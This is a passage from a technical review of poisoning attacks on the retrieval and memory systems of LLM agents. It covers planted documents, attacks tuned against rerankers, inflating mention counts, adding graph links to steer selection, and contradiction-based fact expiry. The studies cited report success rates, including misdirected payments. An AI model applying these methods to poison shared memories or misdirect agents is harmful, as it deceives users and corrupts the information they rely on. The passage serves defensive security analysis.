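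The paper recommends giving keywords at least half the weight (α of 0.5 or less). Its results don't support that choice over α = 0.7, which blocked the attacks tuned to embeddings equally well and was the setting at which doubly tuned attacks succeeded least often. The doubly tuned documents reached the top five at every weighting, but they came up less often for harmless queries as keywords gained weight. This doesn't fit Thornton's explanation that a search which relies more on keywords is more open to documents full of them.

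The benefit also depends on what else the collection contains. On the Wikipedia sample, where hybrid search blocked none of the pairs, it also returned them for 92–100% of harmless queries. Thornton attributes this to security terms being rare in an encyclopedia, which makes documents about bypassing a login the closest match for almost any query that touches on security. In a collection of security questions, many genuine documents use the same terms and compete for the same places in the results.

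A smaller comparison with top-10 results showed the same contrast. The search returned both documents of a pair in four of nine trials on the security collection and in all nine on Wikipedia. The second channel can push a planted document out of the results only if a genuine document gets a higher combined score, and a store with little genuine material on the topic has no such document.

All of these tests searched document collections. An agent's memory may be more like the Wikipedia case for topics the user has rarely mentioned and the security case for the user's daily work, but no experiment tested this.

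### Queries that the agent writes

The user's question is often a poor search query, so many systems rewrite it or split it into parts. An agent can also read the first results and write a follow-up query. In the earlier example of the anxious user, a follow-up query about upcoming commitments would find the schedule conflict directly.

Such queries can reach planted entries that have nothing to do with the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange dinner with a client. The agent finds the client's favourite restaurant in its memory and then searches for how to pay the deposit. A planted note with false payment details may rank first for that query, even though it mentions neither dinners nor the client and could have almost no match with the original request.

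More queries also help an attacker who can't predict the user's wording. Zang and colleagues assume such an attacker, who knows the topic of future queries but not the queries themselves. If a planted entry had an independent 10% chance of appearing for each query, five queries would return it at least once 41% of the time. Rewritten queries resemble one another, so the actual increase would usually be smaller.

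How the system combines results also matters. If it merges the lists from several rewritten queries by rank fusion, an entry returned by only one query will score poorly, whether it is planted or genuine. Results from follow-up queries usually aren't merged. The agent reads each set as it arrives, so an entry needs to clear the cutoff for only one query, just as it would if the system took the union of the lists.

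*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write their own queries, although these agents searched the web and document collections, not a memory of past sessions. For each benchmark question, the researchers wrote a closely related question with a different answer and planted documents that answered the related question truthfully. For example, if the benchmark asked which film officially won Best Picture, a planted document might name the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. A filter for false statements would not flag this document, because what it says is true.

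On the web benchmarks, each time the agent searched, the researchers added the planted documents to the Google results, ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query, and returned the usual number of results. A planted document's rank therefore depended on the query the agent had just written rather than the user's question.

The experiments covered three models on four benchmarks, with 100 questions per benchmark and three runs per question. Planting the documents lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest drop was for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench benchmark, from 69.3% to 52.0%, and the agent gave the answer to the related question in 27% of those runs. Accuracy rose for one pairing of model and benchmark, from 43.0% to 52.3%. The paper suggests that a related fact can serve as a useful clue, and describes a case where the model used one that way.

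Retrieval doesn't explain why some models lost more accuracy than others. The researchers examined 100 runs each of Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash on xbench, and planted text appeared in the search results of every run. Tongyi opened at least one planted document in 74 runs, and Gemini in 2. Gemini's accuracy there fell by only 3.3 points.

In one case, a planted document changed an agent's next query, and therefore which entries it could find. The agent had to find a compound's identification number in a chemical database, but the document gave a molecular weight instead. The agent recognised that this was the wrong kind of number, yet it searched for a compound with that weight and returned the identification number of an unrelated substance. In a memory store, an attacker might use one entry in this way to steer the agent towards a second, although the experiment did not test this.

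The researchers also placed a document by hand at the top of one results page and varied when the agent saw it. The agent adopted the planted answer in 9% of runs when the page came early, 10% when it came in the middle and 15% when it came late. With 100 runs at each position, the six-point difference between early and late could easily be due to chance. If it is real, entries that only a late follow-up query reaches would be more persuasive than those the agent sees at the start.

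In another test, instructing the agent to keep the original question fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it reduced adoption from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy on unaltered searches stayed about the same. These instructions change how the model uses what it reads and leave retrieval unchanged, so they could be added to any of the search arrangements above.

The study doesn't measure how much follow-up queries add to exposure. The planted documents closely resembled the user's question, so a single search with that question would probably have returned many of them. Zhang and colleagues say they set out to isolate the misuse of evidence from its retrieval. To measure the retrieval effect, a study would need planted entries that rank below the cutoff when the search uses only the user's question, and the same total number of results with and without follow-up queries.

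## Second scores: rerankers, recency and use counts

Larger result lists and extra queries let the search return more entries. Many systems then use a second score to decide which of those entries the model will read. This score may come from a reranker, which reassesses how well each entry fits the query, or from priority signals that don't depend on the query, such as an entry's age.

### Reading the query and the entry together

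Standard search computes an entry's embedding before anyone has asked a question. A cross-encoder instead processes the query and one candidate together as a single text and gives the pair a relevance score, so it can relate particular words in the query to particular words in the entry. In the earlier example of the anxious user, it might give the note about a schedule conflict a high score because the conflict could explain the anxiety, even though the note and the question have very different embeddings. A large language model can do the same job by processing the query and all the candidates in one prompt and returning the candidates in a new order.

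This takes far more computation than comparing embeddings, and the system can't do it in advance because each query needs a fresh reading. The reranker therefore sees only a short list. If *C*ₙ(*q*) is the set of *n* entries with the best match scores and ρ is the reranker's score, the model receives

$$\mathrm{Top}_k\{\rho(q,e) : e \in C_n(q)\}$$

An entry's match score must now put it among the *n* candidates, and its second score must put it among the best *k* of them. With *n* = 10 and *k* = 5, a reranker can lift an entry from tenth place to first, but an entry in eleventh place is excluded before the reranker scores it.

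### From tenth place to third

*Can It Reach the Generator?* has the most detailed measurements of how a reranker affects an attack. The researchers built a shopping assistant and altered one product's description to make the assistant recommend that product. The search fetched ten products, and a language model (Qwen3-8B) reranked them and then recommended three. An attack succeeded if the altered product was one of the three.

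In the first test, the altered description was always tenth on a fixed list of ten. Reranking the list before the model read all ten descriptions raised the seven attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. Giving the model only the reranker's top five brought the rate back down by 4.6 points.

Both figures come from comparisons with a model that reads all ten descriptions, so they understate how much the reranker contributes to promotion. A standard search with *k* = 5 would have left out the tenth description, and every attack would have failed. The 16.5 points come from the order of the list, because the model is more likely to recommend products it reads about early.

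The rankings show which attacks crossed the cutoff. Four of the seven use ordinary language. One adds a fixed instruction to the product description, and the other three have a language model write persuasive text. These four attacks moved the product from tenth place to about third on average, and reranking raised their success by 25.5 points. The remaining three attacks add strings of words chosen by a gradient method, which uses a model's internal calculations to find words that push its output in a chosen direction. They moved the product only to seventh or eighth place, and reranking raised their success by only 4.5 points.

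The gradient attacks did badly even though the researchers had tuned them on the model that did the reranking. They had tuned the strings to change the model's final recommendation, and the effect didn't carry over to sorting a list.

The cut to five also affected the attacks unequally. The fixed instruction lost only half a point because it nearly always got the product into the top five. TAP, one of the attacks written by a language model, lost 17 points because it often left the product in places six to ten. TAP's success rate ended 5.8 points lower than with no reranker.

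The researchers then ran the whole search, this time altering the product that the reranker had originally placed last. About one in five of these attacks never reached the reranker, and that share varied greatly by type of attack.

| Type of attack | Reached the reranker | Recommended in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a language model (three attacks) | 88–95% | 40–54% |
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 15% |
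| Gradient-chosen words (three attacks) | 71–77% | under 2% |

The fixed instruction was the most effective attack on the reranker but was one of the least likely to reach it, because it diluted the description. An attacker who relies on a reranker still has to get past the first search. The most successful attack did this by repeating the user's query in its text, which also raised its match score, so not all of its success is due to promotion.

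The reranker also favoured entries at the bottom of its list. The researchers swapped the altered description between sixth and tenth place and left the other eight entries where they were. The reranker put it in the top three more often when it came tenth, whereas a model that read the list without reranking favoured it more when it came earlier. A planted entry that barely makes the candidate list would therefore benefit, at least with this reranker.

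The researchers trained a small filter on examples of the attacks that survived, and it caught nearly all such attacks on new queries. However, when one description in ten was an attack, about 29% of the descriptions it flagged were harmless. Off-the-shelf filters largely missed the two most effective attacks. All the experiments used one model family and one kind of data, so the exact rates may not apply to an agent's memory.

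### A reranker as a defence

A reranker can also push planted text down. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tested this with planted documents that already matched their target questions well. The attack added one document per question to a collection of 361,000 passages. Without a reranker, the planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of the questions. With a small cross-encoder as the reranker, this fell to 73.2%, and the share of questions for which the model endorsed the attacker's answer fell from 57.5% to 46.8%.

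Qian then adapted the attack to also target a high score from the cross-encoder. The planted document now reached the top ten for 79.4% of questions, recovering slightly more than half of what the attack had lost. The model endorsed the attacker's answer for 51.2% of questions. Producing each document took 42 minutes instead of 15, and the text became slightly less natural. This attacker knew which family of reranker the defender used.

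Larger rerankers blocked the original attack more often. The planted document reached the top ten for 73.2% of questions with the original 22-million-parameter model, 68.9% with a 33-million-parameter model and 68.4% with a 220-million-parameter model. Most of the improvement came from the modest increase from 22 to 33 million. Qian didn't test the adapted attack against the two larger models, which may lose some of their advantage for the same reason the small one did.

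Adding keyword search to the embedding search and then reranking the results lowered the figure to 67.3%, and an attack adapted to this combination raised it to 71.6%. The recovery was smaller here because one document had to score well on all three measures.

These are net changes, so the reranker may have moved some planted documents into the top ten while pushing others out. As in the earlier comparisons, most of the planted documents were already in the top ten before reranking, so many more could drop out than move in.

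### Documents far below the candidate list

Wei and colleagues studied documents that start much lower in the ranking. They observe that the first search often fails to return such documents even after an attack, so the documents never reach the reranker. Their sentence-level attack does better than earlier ones, but its success still depends on where the document starts. It moved documents from beyond rank 1,000 into the top ten 34.9% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier attack and 15.6% for a version of their attack that changed only individual words.

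In a separate test, they gave a reranker the 100 best candidates for each query, including the altered documents that had got that far.

| Document's original rank | Reached the top 10 by embedding search | Reached the top 100 by embedding search | In the first 10 after reranking 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | 55.4% | 93.7% | 13.5% |
| 201–1,000 | 51.9% | 84.1% | 8.6% |
| Over 1,000 | 34.9% | 57.5% | 4.9% |

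A longer candidate list let many more altered documents reach the reranker, but the reranker put few of them near the top. Even those that had started between ranks 101 and 200 ended up at an average position of 63.5 out of 100, below the middle of the list. On match alone, 55.4% of the altered documents reached the top ten, compared with 13.5% after reranking. This suggests that reranking would have stopped most of these attacks, although Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective against the reranker.

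However, the attack was not designed to influence the reranker, and Qian's results suggest that an adapted version would do better. A longer candidate list lets the reranker promote entries from further down, but whether a planted entry benefits depends on its wording. An agent's store may contain only a few hundred entries, in which case a list of 100 would cover much of it and the first cutoff would exclude few planted entries.

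### Scores that have nothing to do with the query

*Can It Reach the Generator?* points out that real shopping systems also use ratings, reviews and sales figures, which an attacker can't easily forge. Agent memories often add similar signals to the match score, but many of these are much easier to influence.

The usual formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), a project that simulated human behaviour with characters run by a language model:

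$$S = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the match score. Recency is high for entries the agent accessed recently. A language model rates the importance of each entry, low for eating breakfast and high for the end of a relationship. The system rescales each component to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of memory systems, reports that the released code sets all three weights to 1 and that most memory systems that search their entries still use this scheme.

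With equal weights, recency and importance can together add up to 2 to an entry's score, while relevance can add up to 1. Suppose a planted entry has a relevance of 0.2, a recency of 1.0 and an importance of 0.8, for a total of 2.0. A genuine entry with values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 on the same measures scores 1.7 and ranks below it. The weights from *Measure Before You Manage*, which favour relevance, would reverse the order, giving the planted entry 2.70 and the genuine one 3.85.

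The rescaling also lets a writer reduce a genuine entry's boost without changing that entry, because each rescaled value depends on the highest and lowest values among the entries. If the importance ratings in a store run from 4 to 6, an entry rated 6 gets the full value of 1. After someone adds an entry rated 10, the entry rated 6 gets only 0.33.

### Which signals a writer can raise

| Signal | What raises it | What a writer can do |
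|---|---|---|
| Recency | A recent write or retrieval | Write something new |
| Rated importance | A language model's reading of the text | Choose the wording |
| Mention count | Repeated statements of the same fact | Repeat it |
| Use count | Retrievals | Ask questions that retrieve the entry |
| Past usefulness | Good results after the agent retrieved the entry | Influence the results, or the model that judges them |
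| Bonus for untried entries | Having no record yet | Write something new |

Recency is the easiest signal to obtain, but it doesn't last. The score in *Measure Before You Manage* multiplies recency by 0.99 at each step the agent takes, so recency halves in about 69 steps, before rescaling. An entry planted for use months later would have lost its advantage, and genuine entries written in the meantime would be more recent. But retrieval resets an entry's recency, so an entry that the agent retrieves regularly stays recent however old it is.

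Use counts create the same kind of loop. *Digital Life Project* (2023), a system for animated characters, records how often a character has accessed each memory, as part of a scheme in which some memories grow stronger and others fade. It ranks memories by similarity and a forgetting rate. In any scheme that rewards past retrieval, an entry that is retrieved often early on tends to keep being retrieved. An attacker who can question the agent could drive up a planted entry's count early, but only if at least one question can retrieve the entry in the first place.

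Rated importance is harder for an attacker to control because it depends on both the entry's wording and what the system asks the model to judge. The coding agent in *Measure Before You Manage* asks how relevant an entry will be to later software work, so an entry about anything else should get a low rating. The system keeps each rating for the rest of the run, so a mistaken one would persist. Memory managers that are themselves language models have the same weakness.

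Measured usefulness should be the hardest signal to fake. The records planted in the *MemoryGraft* experiment were presented as past successes. A score based on what happened after the agent retrieved them would not depend on that claim, as long as the attacker can't also influence how the system judges the outcome.

### Repeating other people's facts

The clearest evidence that a writer can exploit a priority signal comes from *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. In the memory product Graphiti, keyword and embedding searches first collect candidate facts, and an optional reranker then keeps the ten mentioned in the most episodes. An episode is a separate piece of text that a user has added, such as a conversation turn. If someone submits an exact copy of an existing fact, Graphiti merges the two and counts one more mention.

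A writer can therefore raise the count of any fact, including someone else's. Suppose the fact that answers a question is ninth in the pool with three mentions, and the eleventh and twelfth facts have two each. If the writer submits each of those two facts twice more, they have four mentions each and move ahead of the correct fact, which drops to eleventh place and out of the results.

The researchers tested this on nine long two-person conversations, with one speaker as the victim and the other as the attacker. They used the 162 of 430 questions they classed as within reach of ten resubmissions. The attacker resubmitted a median of five of the victim's own facts, and the correct fact left the top ten on 83% of these questions. When the attacker instead resubmitted the same number of facts from outside the candidate pool, the correct fact left the top ten on only 3%.

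Before the attack, the model answered 66 of the 162 questions correctly. Afterwards, it got 70% of those wrong, compared with only 2% after ordinary, harmless writes. A second model answered 67 correctly before the attack and got 72% of those wrong afterwards. The 70% applies only to questions the researchers had selected as vulnerable. It amounts to about 46 wrong answers among all 430 questions, or roughly one in nine.

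In this attack, the model reads only facts that the victim's memory already contained, so no entry is planted in the usual sense. The attacker promotes true but unhelpful facts, which raises the cutoff until the correct fact falls below it. A filter that looks for false or malicious text would find nothing. Counting a mention only when it comes from the victim or the fact's original writer left only one of the 66 answers harmed.

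The attack works because the count has no upper limit, so a writer can close any gap in mentions by repeating a fact often enough, provided the fact is in the pool. Graphiti also offers a reranker that favours facts close to a chosen person or thing in its graph, which withstood the same kind of test. With the user at the centre, every fact in the pool was already one link away on 392 of the 430 questions, so extra links couldn't bring any of them closer. Adding ten links didn't change the top ten for any of the 430 questions.

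### Giving untried entries a chance

A usefulness score can't judge new entries because they have no record yet. *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for agents that carry out long tasks, and discusses how its solution to this problem could help an attacker.

Before each action, the agent states what it expects to happen. A second language model, the critic, compares that expectation with the result, marks the action as a success or a failure, and stores advice for similar situations. The marks also update a usefulness score *v* for each piece of advice that the agent had retrieved before acting. When the agent is in situation *c*, the memory ranks advice *e* by

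$$S(c,e) = v_e \cdot m(c,e)$$

where *m* is the similarity between the current situation and the one in which the critic wrote the advice. New advice starts at *v* = 1, the maximum, so that the agent will try it. A new entry with a similarity of 0.60 therefore outranks an older one with a similarity of 0.70 and a usefulness of 0.8, which scores 0.56.

Because the formula multiplies the match score by usefulness, usefulness can never raise an entry's score above its match score. A planted entry with almost no similarity to the situation scores near zero, although in the additive formula it could win on recency and importance. The new entry in the example rises because the system has lowered its rival's score. It can't outrank advice that matches better and has a perfect record.

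Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this starting score gives an entry top priority "before any evidence exists", and they call this a vulnerability. An attacker could exploit it by planting text in a tool's output or a web page. The critic reads that text as part of the result and turns the result into advice, which the agent may retrieve in a later task. The critic also relies on text from the environment to decide whether an action succeeded, so an attacker who controls some of that text might be able to keep the usefulness score high.

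Bad advice should lose its priority as failures accumulate, but at the paper's settings this would be slow. Under the update rule, a new entry with a similarity of 0.8 loses 0.004 after its first failure. If its similarity stayed at 0.8 and every action failed, its usefulness would take about 250 failures to fall to 0.5. The system deletes an entry only after at least 500 rounds of retrieval, and only if the entry appears in fewer than 1% of them, so a planted entry that the agent keeps retrieving would stay.

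The slow updates also limit the benefit of the bonus. Genuine advice also starts at 1 and declines just as gradually, so a new entry has little advantage over an older one with only a few failures. The advantage matters most against advice that has already failed many times, which the designers often intended new advice to outrank. The memory also returns advice only when the agent has the same set of tools as when the critic wrote it, which keeps a planted entry from spreading to very different tasks.

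The complete system solved 441 of 707 tasks, compared with 388 for an agent that carried nothing over between tasks. The experiments don't show how much of that gain came from the usefulness score. In one set of 20 tasks, an agent with the store of advice and its usefulness scores but without the system's planning tools solved 4 on the first pass, while the agent with no such memory solved 8.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a low starting score would weaken an attack, but they tested neither this remedy nor any attack. They also expect a low starting score to hide useful new advice. Under the formula, an entry that started at 0.2 would need five times the similarity of a rival with a perfect record to match its score. The system also ignores advice that scores 0.1 or lower, so an entry that started at or below 0.1 could never be retrieved, and the agent would never find out whether it was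 useful.

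## Links between memories

Rerankers and priority signals use an entry's own text and history. A graph search also uses its connections, so it can return an entry that doesn't resemble the query, isn't recent and has no record of being useful.

A graph memory has nodes for the entries and for the entities they mention, such as people, places and events. When a new entry arrives, a language model usually picks out its entities, and the system links the entry to each one, reusing the entity's node if it already exists. Two entries that mention the same entity are therefore only two links apart, however different their wording. Many systems also link entities to one another, for example a person to an employer.

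Suppose the anxious user from the earlier example told the agent yesterday that a presentation was making them nervous, and the older note about a schedule conflict concerns the same presentation. The question about feeling anxious directly matches yesterday's remark. An entry or entity that the query matches directly is called a seed. The search follows one link from this seed to the presentation and another from there to the older note. It would reach a planted note that mentions the presentation just as easily.

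### How SYNAPSE spreads activation

Jiang and colleagues based SYNAPSE on a theory from psychology, in which thinking of one concept partly activates the concepts associated with it. The system's graph has a node for every conversation turn, linked to the next turn. After every five turns, a language model extracts concepts such as people, preferences and events, and each concept gets its own node. The system also links concepts to turns. In the published pseudocode, it links each concept to all five turns of its batch, whether or not they mention it. Text from another party could therefore be linked to one of the user's concepts just because it arrived in the same batch.

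When a query arrives, the search runs as follows:

1. The system runs a keyword search and an embedding search, and takes the best results of both as seeds. Each seed starts with an activation proportional to its cosine similarity to the query. Every other node starts at zero.
2. Each node keeps half of its activation and passes some along its outgoing links. The system divides the amount passed on by the number of those links, so a busy node sends little to each neighbour.
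3. The seven most active nodes inhibit the less active ones. For each node, the system adds up how far it falls short of each of the seven and subtracts 15% of the total.
4. A formula converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system then repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has completed three rounds.

Step 2 gives node *i* the value

$$u_i = (1-\delta)\,a_i + \sum_{j} \frac{S\,w_{ji}\,a_j}{\mathrm{fan}(j)}$$

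where *a* is a node's activation, *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from *j* to *i*, and fan(*j*) is the number of links leaving *j*. The settings are δ = 0.5 and *S* = 0.8.

The final score is a weighted sum of the match score (0.5), the activation (0.3) and a general measure of how well connected the node is (0.2). The invented example earlier in this report used the same weights. SYNAPSE then passes on the 30 nodes with the highest scores.

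With these settings, a node with an activation of 0.8 and two outgoing links, each with a weight of 0.8, passes 0.256 along each link. After one round, ignoring inhibition, a neighbour that started at zero has an activation of about 0.23, compared with 0.08 for a node that received nothing. The difference adds about 0.046 to the neighbour's final score, which makes up for a cosine similarity about 0.09 lower than a competing memory's. If the sending node had 20 links, the same link would make up for a gap in similarity of less than 0.01.

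A writer therefore gains most from a link to a seed that has few other links. New links can also weaken genuine entries. If a writer adds ten links from a node that had two, each of the node's old neighbours receives only a sixth of what it did before.

Inhibition may be another way to push genuine entries out. Jiang and colleagues describe a case where the system couldn't answer a question about the colour of a jacket because a heavily linked node for an airport trip became so active that it suppressed the turn mentioning a green jacket. A planted entry with high activation could presumably do the same, but they didn't test any attack.

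### What SYNAPSE gains

Jiang and colleagues measured the benefit by switching off parts of the system and testing it on LoCoMo's questions about long conversations. The scores are F1 values, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. Multi-hop questions require several pieces of evidence, and temporal questions concern when things happened.

| Version | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain | Single-hop | Reported average |
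|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35.7 | 50.1 | 25.9 | 48.9 | 40.5 |
| No dilution at busy nodes | 30.2 | 48.5 | 16.8 | 47.5 | 36.1 |
| No graph structure | 35.2 | 25.4 | 21.0 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| No spreading activation | 31.2 | 23.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 30.5 |
| Embeddings only | 27.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 | 25.2 |

The rise from 25.2 to 40.5 slightly overstates the gain, because 40.5 is weighted by the number of questions in each category, while 25.2 is the plain average of the four categories. With the same weighting, the embeddings-only version scores 27.3, so the gain is about 13 points.

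More than half of that gain comes from temporal questions, and links alone don't explain it. Without activation decay, the temporal score fell to 14.2, about the same as with embeddings alone. Removing the graph structure lowered the multi-hop score by only half a point, although links should help most with multi-hop questions.

Another test gives better evidence that SYNAPSE finds entries that match the question poorly. The researchers selected questions whose evidence had a similarity of less than 0.3 to the question, which standard search tends to leave below the cutoff. SYNAPSE scored 42.3 on the multi-hop questions in this group, compared with 39.3 on all multi-hop questions. A-Mem, a competing system that the paper describes as relying on similarity, fell from 32.9 to 14.6. The two systems differ in more than their links, so links may not explain the whole gap.

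### Personalised PageRank and the flip condition

HippoRAG2, one of the memory systems tested in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, spreads scores by personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps restarting at the seeds. At each step, the walker either restarts, with probability α, or follows a random link, choosing heavier links more often. An entry's score is the share of its time that the walker spends there:

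$$\pi = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)P^{\top}\pi$$

Here *r* contains the probabilities of restarting at each node, and *P* the probabilities of moving from one node to another. HippoRAG2 sets α to 0.5, so the walker follows only one link on average before restarting, and most of the score stays close to the seeds. The walk also restarts at records whose text matches the query, so a good match still raises a record's score.

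The scores always add up to 1, which means that a new link can't create any score. It can only divert some from the places where it used to go. If a writer adds links of weight *W* from the seeds to a record *w*, the record gains approximately

$$\kappa(W) = (1-\alpha)\sum_{s}\pi(s)\,\frac{W}{W+\mathrm{str}(s)}$$

where str(*s*) is the total weight of the links that seed *s* already had. *Selection Integrity* calls this gain the capture. The seeds' old neighbours lose score in turn, which it calls the drain. If the drain on the last admitted record is small enough to ignore, the selection changes when

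$$\kappa(W) > m_k - \pi(w)$$

Here *m*ₖ is the score of the last record admitted, so the right-hand side is the boundary gap. This flip condition is the general promotion condition given earlier in this report, with the capture as the boost.

In the paper's worked case, a question has five seeds. Four of them have links with a total weight of 3 and a score of about .001 each. The fifth is a busy entity with links of total weight 20 and a score of .012. A new link of weight 1 takes a quarter of the score that leaves each small seed, but only one twenty-first of what leaves the busy one. The capture is

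$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(4\times\frac{.001}{4}+\frac{.012}{21}\right)\approx .00079$$

The wrong record the writer had chosen was 0.00076 below the cutoff. The capture was slightly larger than this gap, so the record entered the top five in fifth place. The busy seed had three times the combined score of the other four seeds but supplied only about a third of the capture, because its score was split among its many links. The correct record stayed in first place, so the agent could still have answered correctly.

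The researchers tested the condition on four graphs with many thousands of combinations of query and link weight. They compared the expected gain with the gap, including the drain in the calculation. When the gain was less than a quarter of the gap, the selection changed in 2% of cases. When the gain was at least as large as the gap, the selection almost always changed.

They also fixed their predictions for a fifth graph before attacking it. At the lowest link weight, they predicted changes for 34.2% of 732 queries and found them for 35.5%. The predictions were slightly too low at every weight, by up to 5.3 percentage points, because the formula ignores walks that leave the chosen record and return to it. As links got heavier, each increase in weight gave the writer less additional capture, as a later section explains.

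A writer can also do damage by linking the seeds to an entity instead of a record. The score then spreads over every record that mentions the entity, and the records next to the seeds lose some of their score. When the researchers linked the seeds to an entity in the correct record, in a memory built from two-person conversations, the share of questions for which that record reached the top five fell from 59.1% to 48.4%. The correct record gained only a fraction of the diverted score and fell relative to the entity's other records.

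### Promoting someone else's record

The attacker in these experiments chooses a genuine record that belongs to another party and adds links that raise its rank. The model doesn't need to read anything the attacker wrote. *Selection Integrity* calls this selection steering. In its main example, an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shares the memory adds six links, which move an unrelated but genuine passage to the top of the results. The first agent then pays the wrong author, although every passage it read came from a trusted source.

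A writer who can supply only text can do the same, but less reliably. In the earlier test on 200 questions, the writer added one short passage for each seed, relating it to an entity in the first record below the cutoff. HippoRAG2 turned these statements into links, and this brought the record into the top five for 41.5% of the questions. For 36.5% of the questions, the selection changed and contained none of the writer's passages.

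In further runs with 1, 5 or 20 passages per seed, the search returned the writer's passages for only 6–16% of questions. Writing more passages didn't help the writer stay hidden. With 20 per seed, the share of questions where the selection changed but none of the writer's passages was visible fell from 33% to 26.5%.

In 6 of the 8 cases where a correct answer became wrong in the original test, the model had received none of the attacker's passages, so a check on its input would have found nothing the attacker wrote. *Selection Integrity* proposes counting a writer's links only where they touch that writer's own records, a rule that a later section examines.

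Changing the selection usually did not harm the final answer. In a larger test where an agent made payments, the added links misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that it had previously got right, or about 4%. In the shared memory from the example above, the figure was 14 of 132, or about 11%. The rate also depended on the questions. Links made about 3% of correct answers wrong on one set of multi-hop questions, and 20% on another set whose questions were harder to answer from a single passage.

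Some memory systems let an attacker remove a genuine fact instead of outranking it. Graphiti stores each fact as a link between two entities and marks it as expired when a later turn contradicts it, without recording who contradicted it. Across nine conversations, a single turn by the other speaker expired the victim's fact in 158 of 187 cases. When the application searched only unexpired facts, the model failed 64% of the 66 questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 5% after an unrelated turn. The researchers had removed every fact based even partly on the other speaker's words, so the attacker's text couldn't have misled the model directly.

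Links can also change which summary the model reads. To answer broad questions, Microsoft GraphRAG divides its graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many links among themselves, and writes a summary of each. A few new links can move an entity into another community. On the graphs in the study, the median entity needed at most two. One conversational turn of ordinary remarks moved a quarter of 60 chosen entities into the wrong community, and three turns moved half.

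Directly adding six links cut the share of questions for which the model received the right community from 84.5% to 51.3%. Accuracy fell only from 10.7% to 10.4%, but it started so low that the test could hardly have detected much harm.

### Planted content that has to survive the graph

It is harder for an attacker to get the model to read a false statement in a graph memory. Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a direct false answer to each target question, using four sets of questions. It succeeded on 70–97% of questions against plain search and on 57–68% against two graph systems, GraphRAG and LightRAG. These figures may overstate the effect of the planted text. If they use the paper's criterion for untargeted attacks, they include every wrong answer, even those the system would have given without an attack.

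The Stuxnet example shows both causes of this drop, extraction and a ranking that favours well-connected entities. PoisonedRAG's text skips the technique that the malware uses and links Stuxnet directly to a false remedy. Extraction may omit this statement, especially when the language model reads accurate text about Stuxnet at the same time. If the statement enters the graph, the false remedy is a new entity with few links, so it ranks low. The copied query at the start of each planted passage doesn't help the attack either, because the search compares the query with descriptions of entities, not with the original text.

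GRAGPoison, an attack that Liang and colleagues designed, replaces the intermediate step instead of the answer. The attacker finds a relation that several target questions depend on and writes text that states a false alternative, such as a different technique. The attacker also adds a plausible story about why the false relation should replace the true one, and text that connects the alternative to other entities. These connections are a form of promotion because they raise the rank of the false statement without making it more like the question. Liang and colleagues report success rates of up to 98%, with less planted text than earlier attacks because one false relation can affect several questions.

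*KEPo*, the attack on graph search mentioned earlier, also avoids the isolated clusters that ordinary planted text forms. It presents the false claim as the latest development in known facts, which links the claim to entities already in the graph.

GRAGPoison's attacker adds documents to the collection from which the system builds its graph. *ShadowMerge* attacks a memory that several users share, and its attacker can only send messages from an ordinary account. The attack exploits the way graph memories handle contradictions. Suppose the graph contains a relation that marks a substance as crucial to a drug's effect. The attacker's message makes the system store a relation of the same type, attached to the same entity, but with the opposite value. Because the memory doesn't resolve the conflict, a later question about the substance retrieves both relations, and the model has to choose between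 them.

The planted relation occupies the genuine one's position, next to an entity that the question will match, so it doesn't need new supporting entities.

The researchers tested the attack on Mem0 with medical questions, shopping recommendations and tasks that use tools. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer matched the attacker's target and, for tool tasks, the tool call also contained the intended argument. The success rate was 94.5% for medical questions, 90.0% for shopping and 97.0% for tool tasks, an average of 93.8%. Three simpler attacks, adapted to use ordinary messages, averaged 28.9–43.5%.

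| Stage reached, averaged over the three kinds of task | ShadowMerge | GRAGPoison, adapted to messages |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned the planted relation | 94.8% | 57.9% |
| The agent gave the attacker's answer | 93.8% | 43.5% |

The adapted GRAGPoison lost most of its success before the model had read anything, which suggests that the original depends heavily on being able to add documents. When the search returned ShadowMerge's relation, it ranked it first 91.6% of the time, compared with 26.2% for GRAGPoison's. Once the model received ShadowMerge's relation, it nearly always accepted the false value.

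The attack depends on careful preparation. It succeeded 91.3% of the time on a smaller set of tasks. Choosing the entity naively, using a standard template for the false relation, or merely paraphrasing the message each reduced the success rate to between 54% and 57%.

These rates come from very small memories. Each test began with 20 unrelated interactions and one genuine interaction about the target entity, and the search returned up to ten relations, so a planted relation next to the right entity would have had few competitors. Doubling the number of unrelated interactions to 40 left the average success rate at 90.0% on the smaller set of tasks. The rate for shopping tasks fell, which the paper attributes to stronger competition around the products. Competition could be even stronger in a user's real memory, which might contain dozens of genuine facts about a person or project they discuss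 every day. In a small check on Graphiti with tool tasks, the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the attack's success comes from promotion. The attacker words the message to match the target question, so a plain search might have returned it too. Because the main experiments searched only the graph, they can't separate the effect of promotion from the effect of the wording.

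### Links inside the search index

Even a memory without entities or relations may contain links that affect retrieval. Comparing a query with every embedding takes too long in a very large store, so many systems use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at one point, follows links towards entries that are more similar to the query, and returns the best *k* of the limited number of entries it visits. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that with 500,000 documents, exact search took 70.5 milliseconds per query and HNSW took 0.7.

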